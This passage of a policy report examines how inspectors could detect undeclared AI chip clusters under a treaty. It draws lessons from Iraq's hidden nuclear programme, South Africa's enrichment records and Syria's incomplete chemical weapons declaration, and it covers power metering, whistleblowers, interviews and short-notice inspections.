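In the first method, the 50,400 GPUs in the example would provide about 36.3 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared work accounted for only 30 million, the remaining 6.3 million would equal about 8,700 GPUs running other work all month.

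An honest owner could fail this test by using inefficient software. Baker and colleagues note that AI training commonly reaches around 50% of a chip's theoretical speed. If the inspector assumed 50% and the owner had managed only 40%, the declared work would account for 80% of the chip-hours, and the rest would look like secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping owners improve their software, perhaps with compensation, because assuming a lower speed would let a dishonest owner hide more.

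The sensors could go on individual chips, on racks or on a whole data centre. A few standard meters may be enough for a whole site, but other equipment there would add to the error. Measuring each chip would be much more precise, though it might require changes to the servers and would take millions of devices worldwide. Owners may also fear that the sensors could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, open design and that owners be allowed to take apart a random sample of the devices. Inspectors would read the recorded data on site under the owner's supervision.

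Much of this is still only a proposal. Baker and colleagues' list of research problems, most of which had received little or no work by early 2025, includes predicting how much power a given AI workload will use and designing or finding suitable sensors. Funders have supported related hardware work, granting $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices that monitor or restrict AI chips and announcing another $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware-based governance more broadly.

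Companies have measured power and performance on real clusters for their own purposes. Nvidia tested energy storage in the GB200 rack to smooth demand on the grid. Meta found that the speed of its Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day, so conditions in the building can affect the readings even when the work stays the same. Inspectors can use these measurements to help predict how much power declared racks should use, but not to estimate how often a meter would reveal undeclared ones.

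Baker and colleagues recommend piloting the methods and then trying to defeat them. For the energy balance, a company could volunteer a working data centre, and a referee could connect between zero and 100 unlisted racks without telling the inspectors. After enough repetitions, the inspectorate would know how often it detects 15, 40 or 75 racks, and how often it raises a false alarm.

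## Incomplete declarations in arms control: Iraq, South Africa and Syria

Weapons inspectors have dealt with incomplete declarations for decades. In Iraq, they checked the declared nuclear material for years while the government ran a large undeclared enrichment programme. In Syria, they verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014, but they were still finding undeclared weapons in 2026. South Africa is a more encouraging case, because inspectors tested a declared stock of enriched uranium against the records of the plant that had made it.

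### Iraq's undeclared enrichment programme

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors came about twice a year, mostly to count reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found the fuel in place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

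Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit. Iraq was also building plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat to enrich uranium with calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, from the heavier uranium-238. A chip inspector could similarly miss both a hidden hall at a known data centre and a cluster at an undeclared site.

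After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it had that could contribute to nuclear weapons and to accept inspections anywhere. Iraq's first declarations left out the calutrons. But an Iraqi defector told American officials about them, and satellite photographs showed large round objects that Iraq was moving from site to site. In June 1991 inspectors went to a military site near Fallujah and photographed trucks driving off with calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in early July.

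Samples from Tuwaitha also contained traces of uranium that did not fit the activities Iraq had declared. In September 1991 inspectors found papers about weapon design in Baghdad. They refused to give the papers back, so Iraqi troops held them in a car park for four days. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm and admitted that in 1990 it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from its reactor fuel, which the IAEA had been counting. Even with a defector, satellite pictures and the right to go anywhere, inspectors needed more than four years to learn about an important part of the programme.

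Iraq also shows that a gap in the records can be mistaken for hidden weapons. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons and kept poor records of what it had destroyed. For the rest of the decade inspectors compared what Iraq had made or imported with what it could prove it had destroyed, and the totals didn't match. Several governments assumed Iraq was hiding the difference. American search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A chip owner who scrapped 5,000 old accelerators without a witness could leave the same kind of gap, and inspectors might never be able to confirm what happened to the chips.

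### What the Additional Protocol added

Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, this drove policymakers to strengthen the system greatly. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign on top of its ordinary inspection agreement to give inspectors more information and access.

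- The state has to describe every building on a nuclear site, and it must also declare its uranium mines, its fuel-related research (even where this involves no nuclear material), and the manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment. Inspectors can then compare one country's declared exports with what another country says it has.
- Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice. They can take environmental samples, such as wipes of dust from a wall or a bench.

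The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place under its ordinary safeguards agreements, but the request came close to an accusation. It asked North Korea for one in 1993, after samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that investigating a suspect site is politically much easier under an Additional Protocol and happens much more often.

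The same paper finds no known major failure of the stronger system. This is only partly reassuring, because there have been at most a handful of known attempts at serious violations, all of which the system detected, and a secret programme that nobody has discovered would not appear in the record. The estimates of chip smuggling had the same problem, since nobody knew what share had gone unnoticed. States also choose whether to sign an Additional Protocol, and those with something to hide are presumably less willing to.

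For AI chips, similar rules could require an owner to declare every building on a data centre campus, including the ones it says contain no accelerators, and to report chips in storage. Makers of racks and cooling equipment could report what they sell. The paper recommends building a limited system early, with legal powers that inspectors can extend quickly once governments want more, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Writing the wider powers into the first agreement seems wise, because nuclear inspectors got theirs only after a near miss.

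### South Africa's enrichment records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material later that year. It had been making highly enriched uranium since the 1970s at a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, and no international inspector had monitored the plant while it operated. Inspectors could confirm the declared uranium by weighing it, but to check whether South Africa had made more than it declared, they had to work out how much the plant could have produced.

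They did this from the plant's operating and accounting records. An enrichment plant takes in uranium, the feed, and splits it into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with a lower one. Since the total amount of uranium-235 stays the same,

product = feed × (feed concentration − tails concentration) / (product concentration − tails concentration)

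Suppose a hypothetical plant has used 100 tonnes of natural uranium (0.711% uranium-235) to make a product enriched to 90%. If the tails, or waste, contain 0.40% uranium-235, the plant has made about 347 kilograms of product. If the owner says the tails contain 0.43%, a difference of only 0.03 percentage points, the formula gives about 314 kilograms. The owner could then keep the other 33 kilograms, and the declared amounts would still balance. Those 33 kilograms contain about 30 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough that it cannot rule out a bomb.

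This is why inspectors also want to measure the waste. In South Africa, the early calculations did not balance, and the inspectors went back over the historical data with the plant's staff. In September 1993, about two years after inspections began, the IAEA reported that the plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with its feed, given the uncertainties normal for such data. It had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete. This finding is weaker than saying that no uranium was missing, but it was probably the strongest that old records could support.

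In March 1993, six months before the IAEA reached this conclusion, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them before it joined the treaty. The government had already put the uranium from the weapons into the declared stock, so the inventory could be complete even though the government had hidden what the material was for. The announcement led the IAEA to examine the records and sites of the weapons programme as well.

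Two years was fast compared with Iraq and Syria. The South African government wanted to be believed, and most of the highly enriched uranium came from one plant, whose records and staff were still there.

Inspectors could use the same method for AI chips made before a register began. Here the plant is a packaging line, and the uncertain quantity is the yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a line processed 70,000 wafers with room for 15 chips each, or 1,050,000 chips in total. If the producer claims a yield of 80% but the true yield was 83%, it made 31,500 more working chips than it declared. Inspectors in South Africa could at least test the stored waste, but a chip producer may have sent its failed chips to a recycler years ago. Inspectors would then need evidence about the yield from someone else, such as the customer that paid for the working chips. If the packaging firm and the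 chip designer are separate companies in different countries, both would have to falsify their records in the same way to hide the extra chips.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than a thousand people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, oversaw their removal and destruction. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals shipped out in 2014 have been destroyed, and that inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

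This was much more thorough than a random sample. But Syrian government forces kept using chemical weapons, and the OPCW established that they used them at Ltamenah in March 2017 and Saraqib in February 2018 (Arab 48, *سورية تسهل زيارة 32 موقعا*, 2026). Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world, describes how people on social media took the OPCW's work as proof that Syria had no chemical weapons left, although that work covered only the weapons Syria had declared.

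Syria later admitted that its first declaration was incomplete, and amended it repeatedly. Since 2014 the OPCW has listed 26 outstanding issues with the declaration. Syria had resolved seven by May 2026, and the other 19 involve what the OPCW calls large quantities of potentially undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. In July 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had and settle these issues. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights.

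For a decade, inspectors could show that Syria's declaration was wrong but could not find what was missing from it. In December 2024 rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad, and the new authorities let the inspectors in. OPCW teams have been visiting sites since March 2025 and have learned more from several kinds of evidence.

- They took samples from old barrels buried in the ground. The first set, from August 2025, contained a chemical warfare agent and a substance it breaks down into. Four more samples from January 2026 contained another agent.
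- They received 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026 and three more, with over 7,500 pages, in March. By November the total was more than 100,000 pages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).
- They interviewed former chemical weapons experts over several rounds.

The largest find came in May 2026, when the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at undeclared sites near the coast and in central Syria. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June the government amended its declaration again, and in August OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that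 in early November another team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons.

The June amendment leaves it unclear how many hidden sites it revealed. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* lists a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions, and two storage sites at Al-Qutayfah and Homs. Syria's foreign minister described all the sites as concealed by the old government. But Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, describing the two storage sites as places that held the newly found items. On her account, the new authorities may have chosen these sites in 2026 to store what they had found elsewhere.

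### More than a hundred suspected sites

In its May 2026 report, the OPCW counts 26 declared locations and over 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. The leads on the other sites came from intelligence agencies and nonprofit researchers, according to The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn*, which adds that some of the sites may be in caves. Many of the leads may prove to be wrong.

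Sources differ even on how many sites Syria declared. The Media Line gives 27, which matches the OPCW's count of production facilities. Al-Bab gives 41 facilities at 23 sites for the first declaration. These figures can all be right, since one site can contain several facilities and Syria later added to its list. An AI agreement would need to specify early whether a declaration counts campuses, buildings or halls, or inspectors could spend months on discrepancies that result only from counting different units.

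By May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and judged that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. In January the number was two, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. If one in five suspected sites had to be declared, a list of 100 would contain about 20. This estimate is rough because the inspectors did not choose the sites at random. They had reason to start with the most suspicious, so the rate for the rest is probably lower. But the four may not include everything from the May visits, which were still going on when the OPCW wrote its report. The estimate also excludes places that aren't on the list of leads.

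At the pace of the first 14 months, the remaining 80 or so sites would take four to five more years. Security problems forced OPCW staff to leave Syria in March 2026, and the country's ambassador to the UN complained in September that Israeli attacks had led to the cancellation of planned visits. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, has set priorities among the sites. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* quotes her as saying the most urgent task is to assess those "of most concern from a proliferation perspective".

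Undeclared items can also disappear after they are found. In the Aleppo area, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. If an AI inspector found 75 racks in a warehouse and left without sealing it, the racks could disappear too.

Syria's declaration was incomplete under both governments, for different reasons. Al-Bab allows that some of the early omissions may have been mistakes, but the attacks of 2017 and 2018 make it very hard to believe that the old government had just forgotten some weapons. The new government has to correct a list it did not write, while some of the sites are mined and many of the records have been hidden or destroyed. Its list may still have gaps, but there is no good reason to treat them as concealment. The OPCW holds both governments to the same legal duty to declare everything, which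 seems right, because an undeclared weapon is just as dangerous if it was left out by mistake.

### Whether the comparison holds for chips

In all three countries, inspectors needed evidence from outside the declaration.

| What helped inspectors | Example | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The enrichment plant's logs in South Africa | Records of packaging lines and sellers, electricity bills |
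| People | The Iraqi defector, the Syrian experts | Data centre staff, builders, brokers |
| State intelligence | Satellite pictures of calutron parts | Much the same |
| Samples | Uranium traces at Tuwaitha, buried barrels in Syria | None |
| Access to undeclared sites | Fallujah in 1991, Syria in 2026 | Short-notice visits to suspected data centres |

Sampling is the inspection method that works least well for chips. Uranium dust can stay on a wall long after the machines have left, and the Syrian barrels still contained traces of chemical agents when inspectors dug them up. A rack of accelerators leaves no such residue. The closest substitute is the building, since an owner can truck the chips away in a day or two but would need much longer to remove the transformers, cables and cooling pipes. An empty hall with cooling for 10 megawatts calls for an explanation, but it is much weaker evidence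 than enriched uranium because a cryptocurrency mine could have left the same hall.

The supply of advanced AI chips is much easier to track than the supply of calutrons was. Iraq could build calutrons largely from ordinary industrial materials and parts bought from many foreign firms, so no supplier could have told the IAEA how many there were. Hardly any country can make advanced AI chips, and the few companies that make them know how many they have made. This is an advantage over both nuclear and chemical inspections, but it is smaller in China, which has its own chip makers, and for chips that changed hands before anyone kept track.

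A cluster's electricity use should also help inspectors find it, but they could miss this clue. Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya needed a great deal of power too, and Western analysts still did not recognise it as an enrichment plant before the war. Satellites and the software for searching their images are much better now, but someone still has to notice a large power supply and ask what it is for.

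A few dozen undeclared chips, unlike a few dozen chemical rockets, are not a serious violation, so a chip inspectorate can tolerate larger gaps in a declaration. But it has less time to resolve them. If computing performance per watt keeps improving by about 1.6 times a year, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, new chips will be about 450 times as efficient after 13 years, which is how long Syria's declaration has been in dispute. By then a hidden cluster would hardly matter, and its owner would long since have finished training any models on it. If inspectors reached a conclusion in two years, as they did in South Africa, the chips would still be useful, but that speed required a government with nothing left to hide.

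### Whistleblowers

The defector in Iraq and the experts in Syria had worked on the programmes. Baker and colleagues want to make such sources a regular part of AI verification, with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers. All three could uncover any kind of violation, including a hidden cluster, and need little new technology. The monitoring devices in the other layers will probably remain easy to evade until researchers make much more progress.

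A whistleblower programme of this kind would let staff report suspected breaches of the agreement to the verifier in confidence, without publishing anything or revealing other company secrets. They would need protection from both their employer and their government, which may itself be breaking the agreement. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies have already suppressed whistleblowers, and a state has harsher means of doing so.

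How well this works depends partly on how many people know. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, all models from 2023 and 2024. If each of n people has the same independent chance p of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| People who know | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 287 | 76% | 13% |
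| 529 | 93% | 23% |
| 1,254 | over 99% | 47% |

The values of p are invented, and Iraq suggests that even the lower one may be too high for a dictatorship. Thousands of people worked on its nuclear programme. With 5,000 people and a p of 0.5%, there should have been about 25 informants, yet nobody seems to have told the IAEA about the calutrons before the war. People in such a programme don't decide independently whether to inform, because the same fear keeps all of them quiet. When that fear ends, many may talk at once, as in Syria after Assad fell. To hear from them earlier, an inspectorate has to offer a safe way to report and probably a way out of the country for them and their families.

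The contributor counts are also a poor guide to who knows where the chips are. A researcher can start a training run from another city without knowing which building the chips are in or whether anyone has declared them. The electrician who connected the racks knows the building but may not know what it is for. A programme to find hidden clusters should therefore be open to contractors, landlords, drivers and chip brokers as well as the staff of AI companies.

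Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know the secret. If AI systems did most of the research and only 30 people had to know, the chance of a report given in the table would fall to at most 14%. The owner would also have picked those 30 for their loyalty. A hidden cluster would still need some workers to build and run the data centre, so the number who know is unlikely to fall as fast as it would for a secret training run on declared chips.

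### Interviews

Inspectors can choose staff from a company's payroll, question them separately and compare the answers, without waiting for someone to come forward. For example, they could ask five technicians how many racks arrived in a certain month and where each rack went. If four say 40 and one says 55, the inspectors have a reason to check the delivery records. The contradiction alone doesn't show that anyone lied, because the fifth technician may have been thinking of another month.

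The interviews need to be private. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, many scientists would speak to them only with an Iraqi official in the room or a tape recorder running, which made it difficult to learn anything from them. An AI agreement could give inspectors the right to choose whom they interview and to meet them alone, abroad if necessary. Baker and colleagues also mention better lie detection as a possibility, but point out that a government could abuse it.

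### National intelligence

The IAEA has no spies or satellites of its own and relies on tips that governments volunteer, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. An AI inspectorate would probably be in the same position. Baker and colleagues write that a state may be able to gather national intelligence without the other side's agreement, but that such intelligence is more adversarial than the other layers of verification and hard for third parties to check.

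In 1991 intelligence helped inspectors find a real enrichment programme in Iraq. Before the 2003 war, however, the United States and Britain wrongly claimed that Iraq had active weapons programmes. One of their sources, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany code-named Curveball, had made up a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The IAEA checked some of the nuclear claims. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, it told the Security Council that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic and that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

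Inspectors should therefore treat a tip as a reason to visit a place, and report only what they find there. Governments also have to accept the result when a visit finds nothing, which they did not do in 2003. It helps inspectors to ask what a tip is based on, because three governments that report the same hidden data centre may all have heard about it from one informant.

### Inspections of suspect sites

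Suppose that a tip about a hidden cluster has an even chance of being right, and that inspectors who visit the building would recognise a cluster 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that there is a cluster falls to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If the owner has enough warning to clear the building, and inspectors then detect the chips only half the time, finding nothing on the same visit leaves a 33% chance that the building held undeclared chips. The notice period therefore matters a lot. With 24 hours' notice, as under the Additional Protocol, an owner could perhaps remove some racks, but would struggle to hide that a large number had been there. With two weeks, the owner could disguise the hall as a warehouse by filling it with pallets.

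A right to inspect is of little use if governments are unwilling to use it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years, not even in Syria. A government that demands one is openly accusing another, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement could avoid some of this political risk by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year without requiring reasons. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, though only at declared sites. If a few of the AI visits went to large buildings chosen at random, the host would also find it harder to guess which visits followed a tip, which would help protect informants.

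Some hosts will refuse inspection because the building contains a legitimate secret, such as a weapons laboratory. States have accepted considerable intrusion before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. For AI chips there may be an easier way. The 4,000-chip cluster in the earlier example needs about 7.5 megawatts for its racks alone, so a host could show inspectors the building's power connection, generators and cooling from outside. If these could support only 1 megawatt, the inspectors could rule out a cluster of that size without entering the laboratory.
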